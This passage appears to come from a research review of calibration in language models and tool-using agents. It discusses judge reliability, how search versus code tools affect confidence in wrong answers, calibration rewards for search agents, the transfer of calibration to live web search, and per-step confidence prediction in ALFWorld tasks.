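Two people rated 312 WildHallu sentences to check GPT-4o's judgments. Their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's, close to the 0.91 between the two people. This supports GPT-4o's ranking of the sentences but doesn't test whether its ratings are too high or too low overall. If GPT-4o rated every sentence one point too low, the correlation would be the same, but a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.1. GPT-4o also judges WildHallu sentences against the top ten search results, but uses Wikipedia pages for the other two datasets. It may mark down a true detail that the page leaves out, which would make the model look overconfident. This could partly explain Gemma's higher error on PopQA, but Llama's results under the same judge suggest it isn't the main cause.

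Changing the judge used in training affects the level of the model's confidence more than its ranking. When Llama used its own ratings for DPO instead of GPT-4o's, its error on WildHallu rose from 0.050 to 0.098, but the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. With fine-tuning alone, switching to Llama, the weaker judge, lowered the error from 0.152 to 0.090. Perhaps Llama gave lower ratings, which offset the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

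The format also mattered. Hiding the tags on earlier sentences cut the GRPO model's correlation on WildHallu from 0.57 to 0.43, with the same sentences and judge. When Gemma tagged its own text while writing it, as it did in training, GRPO's error on PopQA was 0.089 instead of 0.181, with almost the same correlation. About half of its apparent loss of calibration on PopQA therefore disappears when the model also writes the text.

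### Search results and program output

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without a tool, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it with reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table gives average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison.

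| Tool | Test set | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search almost always returns text, relevant or not, and passages that share words with the question can be mistaken for evidence.

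The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes the subject along with the tool. A better test would use both tools on the same questions. The prompted model's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 63.4% without code to 48.6% with it, so failed programs may have lowered its confidence in a way that wouldn't happen with a model that programs well. Even with code, the model was about 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

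### A reward for search agents

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 as the source. Their reward is

- for a right answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂q²

minus a penalty if the response breaks the format. They wanted even the least confident right answer to earn clearly more than any wrong one. The reward is proper only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. In that case it is just RLCR with a larger bonus for correctness. With both at 0.5, for example, it equals one and a half times an RLCR reward whose penalty is cut to a third, a variant they tested as a separate method.

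Plain RLCR produced a well-calibrated agent with low accuracy. On SimpleQA-verified, a filtered set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the agents had not trained on, the 3-billion-parameter agent had an ECE of 0.027 and an AUROC of 0.98, but its accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 34.8% for correctness-only training. Its Brier score was also 0.027, which matches the ECE because nearly every confidence was close to 0 or 1. The agent had probably learned to give up on many questions and say so, which makes its wrong answers very easy to recognise. RLCR's reward only slightly favours trying. An answer with a 20% chance of being right receives 0.04 more on average than a wrong one with zero confidence. If the penalty were a third as large, the difference would be 0.15.

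### From stored Wikipedia to live search

The next table shows results on the same unseen questions with evidence from either the stored copy of Wikipedia or a commercial web search service. "Calibrated" means trained with the new reward.

| Agent | Correct, stored | ECE, stored | AUROC, stored | Correct, live | ECE, live | AUROC, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness-only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.70 | 76.2% | 0.213 | 0.66 |
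| Qwen2.5-3B, calibrated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.76 | 76.2% | 0.175 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness-only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.78 | 70.3% | 0.204 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.84 | 71.0% | 0.176 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.87 | 85.3% | 0.140 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, calibrated | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.93 | 85.0% | 0.034 | 0.77 |

With live search, the agents found the answer about twice as often, so the overconfident baselines became better calibrated with no change in training. The calibrated agents' advantage in ECE shrank to about 0.03 or 0.04 for the two Qwen2.5 models. Xuan and colleagues nevertheless present live search as a noisier and harder setting, and conclude that calibration transfers robustly to it.

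Qwen3-4B provides the strongest evidence that the overall level of confidence transfers. Its average confidence was at most 0.52 with stored Wikipedia and at least 0.81 with live search, so it rose by at least 0.29 while accuracy rose by 0.43. But its discrimination got worse. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.77, below the baseline's 0.83, possibly because the old copy of Wikipedia often had nothing on the question, which made wrong answers easy to spot. The remaining errors are harder to spot when a live search nearly always finds something relevant.

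The judge is an unlikely cause of this drop, because the questions and reference answers were the same for both sources. The judge may matter more for another odd result. With stored Wikipedia, all three calibrated agents had a lower ECE on the unseen questions than on either training dataset. Search-R1, the training method that Xuan and colleagues extended, rewards only exact matches, and the questions in SimpleQA-verified were filtered more strictly. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the training datasets could therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of their wording. Format also affects the comparison with the baselines, which were not trained to state a confidence and had to add one at test time.

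### Mathematics with a code interpreter

For the mathematics experiment, Xuan and colleagues apparently trained a new 3-billion-parameter agent with the same reward and a code interpreter, instead of moving the search agent to mathematics, so the result is not a transfer test in the same sense. They compared the new agent with one rewarded only for correctness.

| Test set | Correct, calibrated | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, calibrated | AUROC, correctness-only | AUROC, calibrated |
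|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 0.692 | 0.573 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.1% | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 76.9% | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

An agent that always reported a confidence of 0.77 would have ECEs of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.00, close to the calibrated agent's. The calibrated agent therefore seems to have been nearly as confident on AIME, where it failed four times in five, as on MATH-500. Judging mistakes can't explain a calibration error of more than 0.5 on problems with a definite numerical answer, so most of the error must come from the agent's confidence, unless formatting failures were very common.

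### Confidence at every step

These agents state their confidence only once, with the final answer. A user needs an earlier warning to stop an agent before it wastes effort or does damage. Mao (2026) argues in *Thesis Proposal* that existing methods treat each step of an agent's work in isolation and ignore how confidence compounds over the whole task.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, with every action, the probability that it would eventually complete the task. The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The reward for each step was 1 − (q − outcome)², where q was the stated probability and the outcome was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Four variants added small terms to keep the confidences spread out.

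On new tasks, ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and Hathidara notes that much of the improvement comes from learning this base rate. An agent that always stated a confidence of 0.057 would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The ranking improved too. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no clear gain from any variant.

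Over whole attempts, the step number alone predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence, because successful attempts end sooner. The step number, like the length of a reasoning trace, may transfer poorly. Hathidara's experiments can't show whether it does, because the live test in a second environment, TextWorld, used an agent trained there, and agents in a simulated web shop succeeded in less than 2% of attempts.

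Hathidara's results on recorded ALFWorld attempts give a rare estimate of how much of an apparent gain comes from learning the output format. Hathidara counted a missing confidence as 0.5, and the untrained model often left it out. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.52 with those steps included and 0.61 without them. The trained model reached 0.68, so more than half of the rise from 0.52 may come from stating a confidence at all.

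Hathidara's tasks have many dependent steps, but their outcomes are all-or-nothing. LoVeC gives partial credit, but only for single sentences. Neither covers a program that passes seven of ten tests, or a research report in which one early error undermines the later sections. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, and Xuan and colleagues do the same for long reports and multi-step planning. On such tasks, it would be unclear whether a confidence of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of complete success or an expected score of 70%.
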